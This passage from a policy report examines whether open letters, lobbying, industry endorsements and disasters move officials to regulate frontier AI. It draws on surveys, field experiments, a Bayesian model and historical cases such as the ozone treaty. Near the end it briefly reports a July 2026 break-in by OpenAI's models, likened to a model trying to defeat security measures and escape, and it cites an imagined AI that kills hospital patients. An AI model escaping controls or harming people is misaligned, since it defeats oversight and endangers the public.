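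### What officials think

Surveys of officials are a more direct way to find out whether they are open to an appeal, but the good ones cover local officials, who have no vote on federal law. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler, Wei and colleagues, 2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Most supported government oversight of AI. Democrats were more consistently in favour, but Republicans moved to majority support between the two surveys. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, so even those who wanted rules did not necessarily share the advocates' main fear.

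No good survey appears to have asked members of Congress themselves what they think about the risks of frontier AI. The available survey data comes from their staff. Even Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* is based on answers from senior aides.

Those aides mostly want regulation. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* describes a survey by CNCT Capitol Pulse in which 96 percent of Democratic aides and 77 percent of Republican aides said government should be the first to regulate AI. The alternative seems to have been private industry, since the two answers add up to 100 percent in each party, so even an aide who wanted a single light rule could have chosen government. Aides also disagree about who should write the rules. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 percent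 favoured a combination of federal and state regulation.

They were much less confident that Congress would act. In April 2026 only 11 percent of senior aides thought the current Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework, while 43 percent expected protections for children online, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). In an earlier edition, from May 2024 or earlier, the figure for AI regulation was 13 percent. So aides had not become more optimistic, even after several generations of more capable models. By 2026 "federal AI framework" could also mean the preemption bill that Trump wanted, which may be why only 5 percent of Democratic aides thought it likely, against 18 percent of Republicans.

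These figures date from three months before the employees' letter. Most of the public and most aides already wanted regulation, so officials had some reason to respond to an appeal, and after November they had a stronger one. The surveys cannot show that the letter supplied either reason. OpenAI disclosed the break-in only a week before the letter, so even polls taken before and after could not have separated the effects of the disclosure from those of the letter.

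## Experiments: which messages and messengers move officials

Experiments can separate a message's effect from other causes in a way that surveys cannot. If researchers choose at random which officials get a message, those officials should on average otherwise resemble the rest, so a large difference in what they do afterwards probably comes from the message. No known experiment has tested open letters to the federal government this way. One would be hard to run because a published letter reaches every official at once, leaving no comparison group. Researchers have instead tested private emails, phone calls and meetings, mostly with state legislators.

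### Stories and facts about AI

The closest experiment to AI safety advocacy took place in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy and invite them to a webinar. Some emails told a story and others gave neutral expert information. A control group got only basic facts about the think tank. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked a link, registered for the webinar, or attended it.

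Emails with expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control emails, and emails with stories raised it by 34 percent. The difference between the two is too small to call stories better. Both figures are relative increases, so in a hypothetical case where 50 of every 1,000 offices responded to the control email, about 64 would have responded to expert information and 67 to a story.

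*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes one of the stories, about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Legislators of both parties responded to ethical concerns as readily as to economic ones. Offices engaged more in states that had not yet passed AI laws, perhaps because legislators there had more to learn. That fits Leicht's view that advocates did best while officials still knew they didn't understand AI.

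This is somewhat encouraging for advocates, because they don't have to rely on technical evidence even on a technical subject. But neither type of email was about losing control of AI, and Williams's arrest was a real event. Advocates had few comparable stories about frontier models until 2026.

AI was also less partisan in 2021. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* has since examined whether the early bipartisanship in AI policy will last. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* reports that the same evidence affected the parties differently in a trial of emails to state legislators about childhood adversity. Republicans might therefore respond differently to the 2021 emails today.

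Personal stories may also work better when they are the sender's own. Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*, describes five trials at Penn State, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails about substance use sent to federal and state policymakers who had already shown an interest in the subject. The policymakers clicked on a fact sheet more often when the sender described her own experience of substance use or her reasons for studying it. Telling someone else's story didn't help and sometimes reduced engagement. By this logic, officials should engage more with an engineer who describes what she saw at work than with a campaigner who describes it for her.

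A Canadian experiment is a reason for caution. *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy* tested personal stories in invitations to a briefing in the Northwest Territories, and policymakers who got a story were less likely to attend than those who didn't. Severe floods may have distorted the result by keeping some elected officials away. But the researchers also note that few of the earlier studies that favoured personal stories had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it easier to report only the results that worked. (Schiff and Schiff did register theirs.)

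### Who gets a meeting

A meeting takes more of an official's time than a click does. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 House offices to meet about a dozen of its local members, who wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. The representatives all belonged to one party, and none had cosponsored the bill. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, had the group randomly vary only how the request described the visitors. It told 64 offices that they were "active political donors" and the other 127 that they were "concerned constituents". All the visitors had given money to campaigns.

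The representative or chief of staff agreed to meet the "donors" in 12.5 percent of offices and the "constituents" in 2.4 percent, or eight offices against three. If the next rank of senior staff is included, the figures are 18.8 and 5.5 percent. Chance is an unlikely explanation for these gaps, but with so few meetings their true size is uncertain. Being called donors made much less difference to whether the visitors got any meeting at all: 48.4 percent did, compared with 43.3 percent of "constituents". (The article's text gives 51.6 and 56.7 percent for this, but its table shows that those are the shares of offices that granted no meeting.)

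The experiment shows much less about what the meetings achieved. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion in each group, and some of their offices had never answered the meeting request. The House never voted on the bill. Kalla and Broockman say they can learn little from such small numbers about whether access changes positions.

In a later experiment, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how municipalities in five states handled public records requests and found no evidence that donors had greater access (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). This is compatible with the earlier result, because officials have a legal duty to answer a records request, but a chief of staff can choose whom to see.

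This complicates the idea that companies' support helps a letter by making its warning more credible. Anthropic endorsed the July 2026 letter and was also the main known donor to the super PAC network Public First. If congressional offices make time for potential donors, Anthropic's endorsement could get the signers better meetings without convincing anyone that the danger is real.

### Who changes a legislator's position

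The largest effects on actual votes come from experiments in which ordinary people contacted state legislators. *Writing Your Representatives* summarises two, both by Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University. In the first, published in 2009, volunteers sent New Hampshire legislators an average of three emails each in favour of a bill. The emails raised the share of legislators who voted for it by 20 percentage points.

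The second experiment, which Bergan ran with Rick Cole in Michigan, used phone calls and found an effect of about 12 points. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports that the effect did not depend on the legislator's party or gender, or on how competitive the district was. The Michigan study supports the first result, though the effect was smaller and the kind of message was different.

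Congress is harder to influence. A member of New Hampshire's House represents roughly 3,500 people, compared with about 760,000 for a member of the US House. Three emails on one bill may be unusual for a New Hampshire representative, but a congressional office would hardly notice them. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that a campaign can now produce 10,000 messages for about the cost of 100, and that so many form letters arrive that staff have had to find new ways to interpret them. Signing a letter online also takes little effort, so a long list of names may impress an official less than a few phone calls from voters.

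Advocates and lobbyists did much worse in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023), which reports four experiments run in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. The most informative covered 81 of the 99 members of a southern state's lower house. A disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues was assigned to brief 24 of them in person, and a staff member of the legislature's Veterans' Caucus was assigned to brief 29 others. Both gave the same kind of policy information, covering four bills per legislator from a set of 16. The researchers then checked who cosponsored the bills.

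The campaigner had no detectable effect, although he knew the legislature well and met 22 of his 24 legislators. The staff member's briefings raised support by 4 percentage points. The raw difference was more than 10 points, but the smaller figure adjusts for two already popular bills that had by chance gone disproportionately to the staff member. Both gave legislators the same information, so its content can't explain why only the staff member succeeded. The researchers suggest that legislators found a nonpartisan colleague more credible.

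In the other three experiments, a college lobbyist or the president of a colleges' association sent research to about 200 legislators in a northeastern state and asked them to tweet support for education funding. None had a significant effect. In the last, no legislator tweeted support, whether or not the association had contacted them. Legislators expressed public support so rarely throughout the experiments that the researchers could easily have missed a small effect.

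Advocates may have more influence while a bill's sponsors are still drafting it. Camp and colleagues raise this possibility because their lobbyists arrived when the text was largely settled. Green-Lowe's claim that three congressional offices accepted his group's edits would also fit. The setting may also matter. In an experiment by Grose and colleagues that Camp and colleagues cite, lobbying changed positions when lobbyists took legislators' aides to dinner, but not when they lobbied them in the capitol.

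A trial in Congress supports the idea that outsiders can affect the wording of bills. For *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues enrolled 96 congressional offices in 2019 and randomly assigned them to receive either help from matched researchers or, as a control, publicly available research materials. Trained staff asked the assisted offices what they needed to know about child and family policy, then arranged meetings with experts on those questions. Over six months, about 23 percent more assisted offices than control offices introduced a bill that referred to research. The assisted offices were no more likely than the control offices to introduce a child and family bill.

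The researchers in that trial did no lobbying and let each office choose the questions. The signers of an open letter, by contrast, decide what to say before they know what any office wants, so the trial is better evidence for the slow work that can follow a letter than for the letter itself.

The table lists the main results for officials. The percentages are not directly comparable, because a click is a much smaller commitment than a vote.

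| Experiment | Officials | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | Over 7,300 state legislative offices | Stories or expert information about AI | 34 and 28 percent more engagement than control |
| Kalla and Broockman | 191 US House offices | Calling visitors donors or constituents | Member or chief of staff met 12.5 v. 2.4 percent |
| Crowley and colleagues | 96 congressional offices | Help from matched researchers | About 23 percent more offices introduced bills citing research |
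| New Hampshire emails, in *Writing Your Representatives* | State legislators | About three emails each from volunteers | 20 points more votes for the bill |
| Michigan calls, in Bergan | State legislators | Phone calls from constituents | About 12 points more support |
| Camp and colleagues, staff member | State legislators (29 to be briefed) | Briefing by a legislative staff member | 4 points more support |
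| Camp and colleagues, advocates | 81 to 210 state legislators per experiment | Information from advocates or lobbyists | No significant effect |

Employees of AI companies don't fit neatly into any of these groups. They know more about the models than a constituent does, but most members of Congress probably represent few of them. Unlike the staff member in the veterans experiment, they also aren't neutral.

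### Whether warnings of extinction distract the public

Critics of AI safety advocates often say that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024, with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

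The warnings modestly raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce it; the estimate was 0.11 points in the other direction, indistinguishable from zero. In the first experiment, the existential headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms.

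So reading about extinction does not seem to make people care less about bias or job losses, at least in the short time before they answer a survey. But a person can worry about both, while a Senate committee that holds a hearing on one has less time for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The results therefore don't settle whether Deborah Raji was right to fear that safety-minded fellows would draw Congress away from present harms.

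### How much an endorsement against interest should count

The veterans experiment suggests that legislators discount a message when the messenger wants something. The staff member had no obvious stake in the bills, whereas an endorsement against interest comes from someone who appears likely to lose by it, such as an employee who asks the government to restrain her employer's main product. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why such support can be so informative and how easily it can lose its value. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

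Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI poses a serious danger. AI safety advocates then warn him about it. He believes they would do so with probability 0.95 if the danger is real, but also with probability 0.80 if it isn't, since warning about AI is their job. The rule divides the chance of a correct warning by the chance of any warning:

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.095 / 0.815 ≈ 12 percent

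The warning barely changes the official's estimate. He doesn't think the advocates are lying, but he expected them to give it either way. He would learn more if they stopped warning him, because their silence would lower his estimate from 10 to about 3 percent.

Now suppose that employees of a leading AI company sign a public warning. The official thinks they would do this with probability 0.30 if the danger is real, because many would fear for their jobs, and with probability 0.05 if it isn't:

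(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.030 / 0.075 = 40 percent

The employees are much less likely than the advocates to speak up about a real danger, but their warning is much stronger evidence that the danger exists. The employees are 6 times as likely to give a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, while the advocates are only about 1.2 times as likely.

This advantage depends on the official's view of the employees' motives. He might suspect that they want rules that would burden smaller competitors, or that they are advertising their products' power. The White House alleged a commercial motive behind the July 2026 letter. If he thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they would sign for commercial gain even without any danger, the same letter raises his estimate only to about 14 percent. His suspicion removes most of the endorsement's value, even though it is not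 evidence against the danger.

Merely suspecting the bad motive is enough to weaken the letter's effect on him. If he gives the motive a 50 percent chance of being true, the probability of seeing a letter when there is no danger is halfway between 0.05 and 0.20, or 0.125, and his estimate of the danger is 21 percent. People who sign for money might also be readier to sign when the danger is real, which would offset the effect a little. If he is convinced of the motive and this raises the probability of a letter when there is danger from 0.30 to 0.40, his estimate is 18 percent instead of 14.

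If an official suspects that large companies want regulation to burden smaller rivals, signers can respond by supporting a rule that exempts those rivals, which should make the suspicion less plausible. The main safety duties in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act spared smaller developers, so a large company's support for those duties would be better evidence of its sincerity than its support for regulation in general.

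How much a second endorsement adds depends on whether the official thinks it is independent of the first. Suppose employees of another company also sign, with the same probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05. If he thinks they made up their minds independently, his estimate rises from 40 to 80 percent. If he thinks both groups signed for the same reason, so that the second would always follow the first, it stays at 40. Real employees read the same papers and often move between the same companies, so his estimate should fall somewhere in between, and 1,100 signatures are much weaker evidence than 1,100 independent judgments.

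The number of people who didn't sign also matters. If 1,000 employees see the letter and the two probabilities apply to each of them, the official would expect about 300 signatures if the danger is real and about 50 if it isn't. A letter with 60 names should therefore make him less worried, even though it might look impressive in a headline. He also has to allow for people who agree with the letter but are afraid to sign it, which makes a low count less reassuring.

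An official who believes the warning may still reasonably reject the remedy. Suppose he puts the harm from a real danger at 100 units and thinks an audit law would prevent a fifth of it, at a cost of 3 units whether or not the danger is real. At his original estimate of a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, the law's expected benefit is 2 units, so he opposes it. At 40 percent, the benefit is 8 units and he supports it. If he then comes to suspect the signers' motives and lowers his estimate to 14 percent, the benefit falls to 2.8 units and he opposes the law again.

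But if he thinks the law would prevent only a twentieth of the harm, the benefit at 40 percent is 2 units, and the employees' warning does not give him enough reason to vote for it. To change his mind, someone would have to show him that audits work, and engineers who know a great deal about an unreleased model may have no special knowledge of whether they do. Similarly, the safety groups that opposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act were convinced of the danger but objected to what the bill would do to state laws.

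## Historical cases: scientists' letters, accidents and industry support

Scientists have been sending Washington warnings since at least 1939, and historians have traced what happened to several of them.

### Szilard's appeals of 1939 and 1945

The physicist Leo Szilard initiated both the most famous letter that a president acted on and a petition that no president read. In the summer of 1939, he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, so he drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August. It warned that extremely powerful bombs of a new type were conceivable, and asked the government to keep in touch with the physicists studying chain reactions, help them find money and secure a supply of uranium.

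Szilard gave the letter to Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt's. Sachs insisted on presenting it in person so that it would "come in by way of the ear", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The outbreak of war delayed the meeting until 11 October, ten weeks after Einstein signed. OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, an official history from the US Energy Department, describes Roosevelt as noncommittal at first and worried about the cost. Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning. On 19 October Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*, told Einstein that he had convened a board to "thoroughly investigate" the uranium question. The board's first grant was $6,000.

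Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls it "vital". Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, thinks the United States might well have built the bomb at about the same time without it. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and by early 1941 his uranium committee had concluded that atomic bombs were possible but unlikely to be ready soon. British scientists had meanwhile found that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought, and they sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure the Americans understood. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, took the work away from the committee and sped it up only after that.

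Wellerstein's account better explains why progress was slow for two years after the letter. The letter clearly led to the committee, but the British findings are a more likely cause of the bomb project. He attributes the letter's fame to the government, which slipped copies of it into its official report on the bomb after the war because the support of a well-known pacifist helped to justify the weapon.

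By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and Szilard wanted to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japan without warning. He belonged to a committee of seven scientists, chaired by the physicist James Franck, at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. That month *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack would make it harder to prevent a nuclear arms race, and proposed first showing the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place.

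Franck took the report to Washington to give to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, so he left it with an assistant. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read it, although *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says he responded by asking four scientific advisers for their view. Within days, the proposal did reach those advisers, who included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, but they rejected it. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues wrote in *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee* that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" and that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems.

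In July, Szilard and 69 co-signers tried again with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). They asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project and disliked Szilard, insisted that the petition go through official channels. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), it passed from one official to the next until it reached Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as "Secret", and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

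The obvious difference between 1939 and 1945 is that Sachs delivered Szilard's first letter, while Groves blocked his petition. Szilard also made very different requests. He first wanted a little money for research that might protect the country from Germany, and later wanted a president at war to hold back a weapon that had cost about $2 billion. Lilli Hornig, a chemist on the project, believed that the military had decided long before to use the bomb, so delivering the petition might not have changed anything.

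The signers also took a personal risk. Officials later listed them as "Important" or "Not Important" and recorded when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with the signers' job titles, concludes that officials probably used these lists to retaliate.

### A test ban and a research moratorium

The chemist Linus Pauling campaigned more publicly. In January 1958 he and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists calling for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. By the end of that year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones.

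Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize, but there are strong rival explanations for the treaty. In 1954 fallout from an American test made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, and India's prime minister called for a halt to testing. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both superpowers a reason to reduce tension. Negotiators had also argued for years about inspections, and they avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from a distance. The petition may have helped make fallout a public issue, but the campaign was already under way by then, and the petition came too early to explain the timing of the treaty. The treaty also met only part of the petition's demands, since underground testing went on for decades.

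The biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues got nearly everything they asked for in a letter to *Science* in July 1974. The letter was about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. It asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until someone had assessed the dangers. It also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee and consider guidelines. The NIH set up the committee that October. About 150 people attended the meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, where AI researchers later drew up their 2017 principles. The NIH issued guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

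No accident had forced anyone to act. The signers and their colleagues did these experiments themselves, so they could meet the first request without waiting for officials. Congress did not have to pass a law because the NIH paid for much of the research and could make compliance a condition of its grants.

A less flattering explanation is that biologists wrote mild rules to avoid harsher ones from outsiders. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some experiments at Harvard in 1976, and Congress considered several bills in 1977 but passed none. The NIH soon began to relax its guidelines, which never bound private companies that took no federal money. Like Berg's group, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* sought limits on their own field, but no federal agency pays for most frontier AI research, so none could impose limits as a condition of funding.

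### The ozone layer

The closest precedent for the July 2026 letter is the campaign to protect the ozone layer, in which industry supported an international remedy after an alarming discovery. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in a paper that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. A single chlorine atom could destroy many ozone molecules because the reactions did not use it up.

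DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) write in *There's Money in the Air* that the company first responded by helping to pay for research, asking Congress to wait two or three years for the results, and warning that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people. It also promised to stop production if credible research found a serious threat. According to Greenpeace's hostile case study, *Du Pont*, the company advertised that promise in *The New York Times* in June 1975, and two weeks later a trade magazine reported that its chairman had called the theory "a science fiction tale".

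Other companies moved before the government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other makers of consumer products followed, which put as much as 25 percent of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols. After the National Academy of Sciences reported in 1976 and 1977, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate dangers to the ozone layer, and a federal ban on most aerosol uses followed in 1978, according to *Ozone Depletion Revisited*. The ban took four years and came without a visible disaster. Consumers barely noticed it because other sprays worked nearly as well.

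Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to change. In 1980 the EPA proposed extending the rules to them, but public interest had faded once the aerosols were gone. The National Academy then cut its estimate of future ozone loss from about 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan administration had little sympathy for new regulation. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. Progress on the issue stalled for about five years.

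In spring 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Scientists had expected a slow global decline and could not agree whether chlorine or natural causes had produced the "hole", but politicians acted before the question was settled. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one", because the image of a hole drew attention that a declining trend could not have.

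In September 1986 an industry alliance that DuPont had helped to found endorsed international limits on CFC production, and DuPont then did the same. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required production to fall by half by the end of the century. Strong evidence that chlorine had caused the ozone hole appeared only after the signing. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month an international panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000 and to create a fund to help poorer countries. President George H. W. Bush later moved the American deadline forward to the end of 1995.

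### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont said it had followed the science. Heckert claimed that once hard evidence appeared, "we didn't hesitate to act", and another official told Congress that in the week of the 1988 decision nobody had discussed its effect on the company's finances. The timing of that decision supports their account. But DuPont's more important move came 18 months earlier, when the cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute. Science contributed to that move too. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, used models similar to those in a recent international assessment. They found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario.

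Fear of regulation better explains why DuPont wanted a treaty. Steed and the director of the industry alliance thought strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted first. DuPont had seen the aerosol ban hurt American producers, who lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market while European rivals went on selling CFCs for aerosols. A treaty would limit foreign producers too, and would probably be milder than a national ban. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten.

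The company also expected to make money from the change. Competition had kept CFC prices flat in real terms for more than a decade, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few companies could make them. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* (MIT Sloan Management Review) quotes DuPont's Michael Parr as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Patent expiry is a poor explanation for DuPont's 1986 decision, though some observers say the company needed new products because its CFC patents were expiring. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) dates their expiry to the 1940s.

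DuPont's profits from CFC substitutes depended on regulation. The company had dropped its research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were legal. A worldwide limit would create a market for them, so DuPont could fear American rules and still hope to profit from international ones. No single motive explains the whole sequence, and Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that science, politics and economic incentives were all necessary to the treaty. One case cannot prove that, however, and they relied partly on DuPont officials, who had reason to describe their company as far-sighted.

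European manufacturers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes. An official who shared their suspicion would have been right to treat DuPont's support as weak evidence that CFCs were dangerous. The support was still very useful to him because it showed that a phase-out was practical and removed its strongest opponent. Once the industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years, the EPA and environmental groups could push for a complete end to CFCs.

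An endorsement can therefore help a measure pass even when it is weak evidence of the danger. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and it had a substitute to sell to the same customers. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, depend on frontier models and have no obvious substitute, although they might gain from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Their support for slowing down would be better evidence of sincerity than DuPont's was, but also easier to abandon if it became expensive.

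Even DuPont gained less than it had expected. Congress taxed the company's windfall profits and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics manufacturers, its most profitable remaining CFC customers, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or stopped cleaning them.

### When a disaster changes policy

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a general explanation for such changes in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He argued that three things happen largely separately in Washington: officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work on proposals, and politics shifts with elections, public mood and pressure from organised groups. A major change is likely when all three briefly come together, in what Kingdon called a policy window, and someone is ready to connect them. The window closes when attention moves elsewhere, sympathetic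 officials leave, or nobody has a workable proposal.

The theory fits ozone well. In 1982 the problem seemed to be shrinking, affordable substitutes did not exist and the administration was hostile. By 1987 all three had changed, although Reagan was still president. The theory also fits Szilard's petition, which had a problem and a proposal but no political support. Its weakness is that historians can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and some favourable politics after a law has passed. It would be more convincing if researchers used it to predict which bills would fail.

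In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Thomas Birkland studied natural disasters and industrial accidents as focusing events, which are sudden, harmful events that draw the attention of officials and the public to a problem. He found that most of these events changed which issues dominated the agenda. Interest groups often joined in afterwards, some trying to expand the issue and others to contain it. An event can therefore also help opponents of regulation if they succeed in presenting it as an isolated mistake.

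Getting on the agenda does not guarantee a law. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and the highly visible damage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spills, with a law passed the next year. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to less policy change, because its effects were hard to see and politicians were already deeply divided over nuclear power.

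Preparation also seems to matter. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise Birkland's findings on testimony to Congress. When no particular earthquake was under discussion, witnesses on earthquakes talked mostly about the federal programme for reducing earthquake damage. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mostly about disaster relief, whether or not there had just been a storm. Earthquake specialists had a preventive policy to promote after each earthquake, while hurricanes mainly led to requests for cleanup money.

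Pictures of the ozone hole were easy to understand, and campaigners had been explaining the danger for a decade. These findings suggest that without those advantages it might have had little effect, because it was as invisible as radiation and over a continent where almost nobody lived. The earlier aerosol ban reduced the harm, but it also convinced much of the public that the government had dealt with the problem. A voluntary agreement on AI could have the same effect.

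### Whether an AI "warning shot" would help

AI safety advocates use "warning shot" for a smaller AI disaster that might alert people to the danger of a larger one. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Nate Soares (2022), who headed MIRI, argued that governments would probably waste such a warning. Early in 2021 he had advised fellow advocates to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. He thought that after a pandemic that killed millions, they should be able to persuade governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more infectious or deadly. Few people had a financial interest in that research, and governments paid for much of it. If advocates failed there, he expected them to fail with AI, which has enormous commercial interests behind it. Nearly two years later he judged that they had achieved "approximately nothing".

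Soares's argument depends on the pandemic being the easier case, but in some ways it was not, because governments never agreed on whether research had caused it. The link to research was clearer in 2014, when federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples. A few months later the government suspended funding for some gain-of-function research, and the suspension lasted until 2017. In May 2025 Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research pending a new policy. Neither measure was the global ban Soares had in mind, and the second came five years after the pandemic began, under a president who blamed a laboratory for it. But 2022 was too early to conclude that the pandemic would have no effect.

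One person who replied to Soares wrote that activists outside the movement normally expect major legislation to take six to ten years. The older cases support this, since the ozone treaty came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper. Another said that advocates got $30 billion for pandemic preparedness into a draft of President Biden's spending plan and then lost it. This person suggested that the advocates had enough connections to get the money on the agenda but too little power to protect it. A third had worked on pandemic policy in Britain and found it easy to influence.

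The most direct reply listed times when governments had acted strongly: after the September 11 attacks, before the expected "Y2K" computer failures in 2000, and in the Nunn-Lugar programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons. A defender of Soares answered that controlling advanced AI is harder than any of these, so a government would have to perform better than any government ever has. The critics have good evidence that warnings and disasters can lead to action, but Soares mainly doubts that the action would be good enough, and evidence from past disasters can't settle that question.

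Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, also rejects waiting for a disaster, but she thinks one could help if advocates prepared for it. For that to happen, she argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, people must already know what kind of event would confirm that AI is dangerous, recognise it quickly when it happens, and see what to do next. She imagines an AI system that kills intensive-care patients in many hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the cause, most people have lost interest.

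The ozone hole nearly meets her conditions. Nobody had predicted it, but the theory that CFCs destroy ozone was 11 years old, so people could quickly connect the two, and the obvious remedy was to make less of the chemicals. Three Mile Island suggests a limit to her argument. Both opponents and supporters of nuclear power had prepared a clear account of what an accident would mean. When both sides have done that, an accident may only make them more certain of what they already think.

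For AI, the type of incident probably matters too. A contributor to the online discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* thought the most convincing would be a capable model caught clearly trying to defeat security measures and escape. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models is much closer to that description than a pandemic is. The federal restrictions on Anthropic's models that spring are also evidence that Washington can respond to a warning, because officials acted before any known disaster. However, they were worried about human hackers and foreign militaries, so the restrictions do not show that officials would respond well to a loss of control.

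### Comparing the cases

The table shows which of five conditions each case met. Some entries are matters of judgment.

| Case | Incident | Industry support | Narrow request | Ready measure | Direct access | Result |
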